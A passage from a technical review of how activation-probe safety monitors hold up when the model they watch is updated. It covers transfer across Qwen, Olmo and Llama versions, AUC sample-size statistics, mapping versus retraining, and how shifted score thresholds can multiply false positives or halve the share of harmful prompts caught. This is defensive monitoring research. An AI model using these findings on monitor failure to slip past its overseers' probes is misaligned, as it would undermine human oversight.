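Applying a probe unchanged is only worth trying if the two models share coordinates, and version numbers are a poor guide to whether they do. Sweeney found almost no matching coordinates between the smallest Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models. Yet when Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applied probes for harmful prompts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUC only fell from 0.979 to 0.975. That would be extremely unlikely with unrelated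 coordinates, so the 7B Qwen2.5 model probably started from its predecessor's weights. Sweeney's method of pairing coordinates could show in advance whether two models share them, using only unlabelled text.

It also matters which stage of training separates the two models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later stages, but the base models' directions had cosines of only 0.72 and 0.83 with these. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also found the largest change in OLMo 2 7B at supervised fine-tuning, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 before levelling off. A probe trained on a chat model therefore has a fair chance of still working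 after further tuning, but transfer is harder from a base model, as from Llama 3.1 8B to its R1 distillation.

However, a probe can still fail on a model descended from the one it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two chat models and applied them unchanged after various updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, did so in 43%. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes for private information and in 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the successful transfer from Llama to its distillation may be a favourable case.

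Duan suggests that probes for private information got worse partly because some of the updates retrained how the model handles that information. R1 distillation retrains how long a model reasons, so a length probe could get worse for the same reason. But safety training did little damage to the XSTest probes, so changing a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it.

### Labels have to come from the new model

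A harmfulness probe can keep its labelled test set when it is reused on a new model, but a plan probe needs new labels because its labels depend on what the new model writes. Suppose that on 20% of the stored prompts, the new model gives a short answer where the old model gave a long one, or the reverse. Scored against the old labels, a probe that read the new model's plans perfectly would be 80% accurate, while a probe that only predicted the old model's behaviour could be 100% accurate.

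Testing a plan probe therefore requires running the new model on every test prompt until it finishes its answer. With 2,000 prompts and an average of 3,000 tokens per answer, which is plausible for a reasoning model, it has to generate six million tokens. Testing a harmfulness probe would only require the model to read the prompts, or about 200,000 tokens if each has 100. If the model samples its answers at random, running each prompt several times multiplies the number of tokens to generate.

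A program can count tokens or record which option the model chose, but a label such as "abandons its first approach" requires a person or another model to read the answer, and someone has to check how reliable that reader is. Rare outcomes also require generating more answers. If the new model gives short answers to only 5% of prompts, finding 100 short answers takes about 2,000 attempts.

### How many examples are enough?

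A small test can easily miss a loss that matters. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUC in 1982. With A for the AUC, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of positive and negative examples, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both score above a random negative, and Q₂ the probability that a random positive scores above two random negatives.

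For an AUC of 0.90 and 100 examples per class, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the numerator, 0.09, 0.81 and 4.22, add up to 5.12. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.023, and a 95% margin of error of about 0.044. A true loss of 0.03 could easily go undetected. Tsatsos measured a gap of about that size (0.033) between the reused and retrained probes on Llama's distillation.

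| Examples per class | Standard error at an AUC of 0.90 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Comparing two probes adds a second source of error. Suppose the old probe's true AUC on the new model is 0.87 and the retrained probe's is 0.90. If each probe is tested on a separate set of 100 examples per class, the standard error of the difference is 0.034, and a conventional significance test would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,000 examples per class.

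Testing both probes on the same prompts takes far fewer examples, because the probes tend to do badly on the same ones. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, about 210 examples per class are enough. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. The old probe then passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough for the probe to pass, since a very small test would almost always produce one.

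The old and new models disagree on only a minority of the prompts, and one class may contain very few of these, so the test set needs to be larger. Finding the disagreements also requires the old model's answers to the same prompts, which are worth saving before that model is switched off. If the retrained probe also fails on the disagreements, both probes may be relying on features of the prompt, which a text-only classifier would detect with less compute.

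### Mapping or retraining

If the old probe is not accurate enough on the new model, Duan recommends trying repairs in order, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The first is a map from the new model's hidden states back to the old model's, which requires no labels. The next three are adjusting the scores, fitting a small classifier on a few labels, and retraining in full. In 216 tests of this approach, 111 probes needed repair, and the map was enough for all of them, though maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts failed.

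Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a monitor. For private information, the best maps exceeded this standard, with AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Shire and Kim describe more mixed results from an anonymous submission, *Fighting the Drift* (2026), which followed probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but sometimes it stopped improving early or did worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

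Fitting a map requires *paired activations*, hidden states from both models on the same inputs. The old model must still be available, unless someone saved its hidden states along with the text. For an affine map between spaces of 4,096 dimensions, 20,000 prompts is a reasonable number. If each prompt has 100 tokens, each model has to process two million tokens. This is faster than generating the same number, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Storing the hidden states for one token per prompt at one layer takes about 330 megabytes for the two models together.

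Anchors require far fewer inputs, but those inputs have to resemble the prompts the probe will be used on. Bakker and Louizos found that real conversations from Toxic-chat were further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails prompts were, and suggest that this poor coverage contributed to weaker transfer.

Mapping a plan probe to a new model saves less labelling than it seems to, because showing that the mapped probe works takes several hundred labelled answers from the new model, and some of those answers could train a new probe instead. Retraining may also produce a better probe than the old one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that further training of Olmo 3 base models lowered the error of truth probes at every number of training labels tested.

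Retraining is usually simpler when a program can assign the labels, as with answer length. Mapping is more attractive when people have to read every answer to label it, or when many probes use the same layer, because the same map can work for all of them.

### A stable AUC and an unusable threshold

A probe that passes all these comparisons can still raise far too many alarms. Suppose a length probe's scores follow a normal distribution with spread 1 in each class, with mean 0 for short answers and 2.33 for long ones. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of short answers and catches half of the long ones. Now suppose the new model shifts or stretches all the scores:

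| Change to every score | AUC | Short answers flagged | Long answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1% | 50% |
| Add 1 | 0.95 | 9% | 84% |
| Subtract 1 | 0.95 | 0.04% | 16% |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.95 | 6% | 78% |

Shire and Kim measured this effect in 18 tests covering 16 model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The rate rose from 1.01% on the base version of Mistral 7B to 15.12% on its chat version. It roughly doubled from Llama 3.1 8B to its Instruct version, even though the AUC rose slightly. Between two chat versions of Mistral 7B, the probe instead flagged too few prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

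Changes in the mean and spread of the scores explained most of this. In 57 of the 63 tests for which Shire and Kim registered predictions in advance, these changes accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The shift in the mean alone did so in 46. The false-positive rate can rise even when the two models' hidden states are very similar overall. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure, and the rate still tripled.

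For harmful requests, the threshold is easy to correct. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false-positive rate on other prompts returned to within 4% of its target. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a similar routine for security software. But the threshold depends on only about ten high-scoring prompts, so with one set of 1,000, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

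Resetting the threshold of a plan probe takes more care because the new model's answers may turn some stored negatives into positives. In the example above, suppose 10% of the prompts that used to get short answers now get long ones. A threshold that flags 1% of the whole stored set would rise from 2.33 to about 3.6, and the probe would catch only 10% of long answers instead of 50%. The threshold should therefore be set using only the prompts that still get short answers, which requires running the new model on the stored prompts to identify them.

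A few new labels can be enough to reset a probe's threshold, but resetting it can also lower accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Where positive cases were rarer than in training, the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one, and resetting it with eight labelled videos recovered 93% of that gap. Where the proportion of positive cases had not changed, the old threshold was within one point of the best, and resetting it with the same number of labels reduced accuracy.

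A probe moved to a new model with a map still needs to be recalibrated. Across nine of Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine with an affine map and in six with a rotation.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of this evidence comes from open models released in 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Shire and Kim's largest model had 9 billion, and Duan's two models had 2 and 7 billion. The tests on R1 distillations cover only DeepSeek's recipe. Few of the experiments concern output the model hasn't yet written, so the procedure for plan probes relies heavily on results for harmful prompts.

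Even similar updates have produced different results. Duan found a median AUC loss of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found a loss of about 0.009 in nine runs on one Mistral model. The models, data and properties all differed, and Shire and Kim can't say which of these caused the gap. Results on one model are therefore a weak basis for skipping the tests on another.

The largest gap concerns big models trained heavily by reinforcement learning. Tsatsos had to exclude the reinforcement-learning models because they barely differed from their base models. Better models for such tests are now available, at least at small sizes. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including a version of Olmo 3 7B that its developers trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage.

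*Decodable In-Context State* followed a related version of Olmo 3 7B, trained on programming, through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while probes for that information showed no clear trend. But the researchers refitted the probes during training, so the result doesn't show whether a probe fitted at the start would still have worked at the end.
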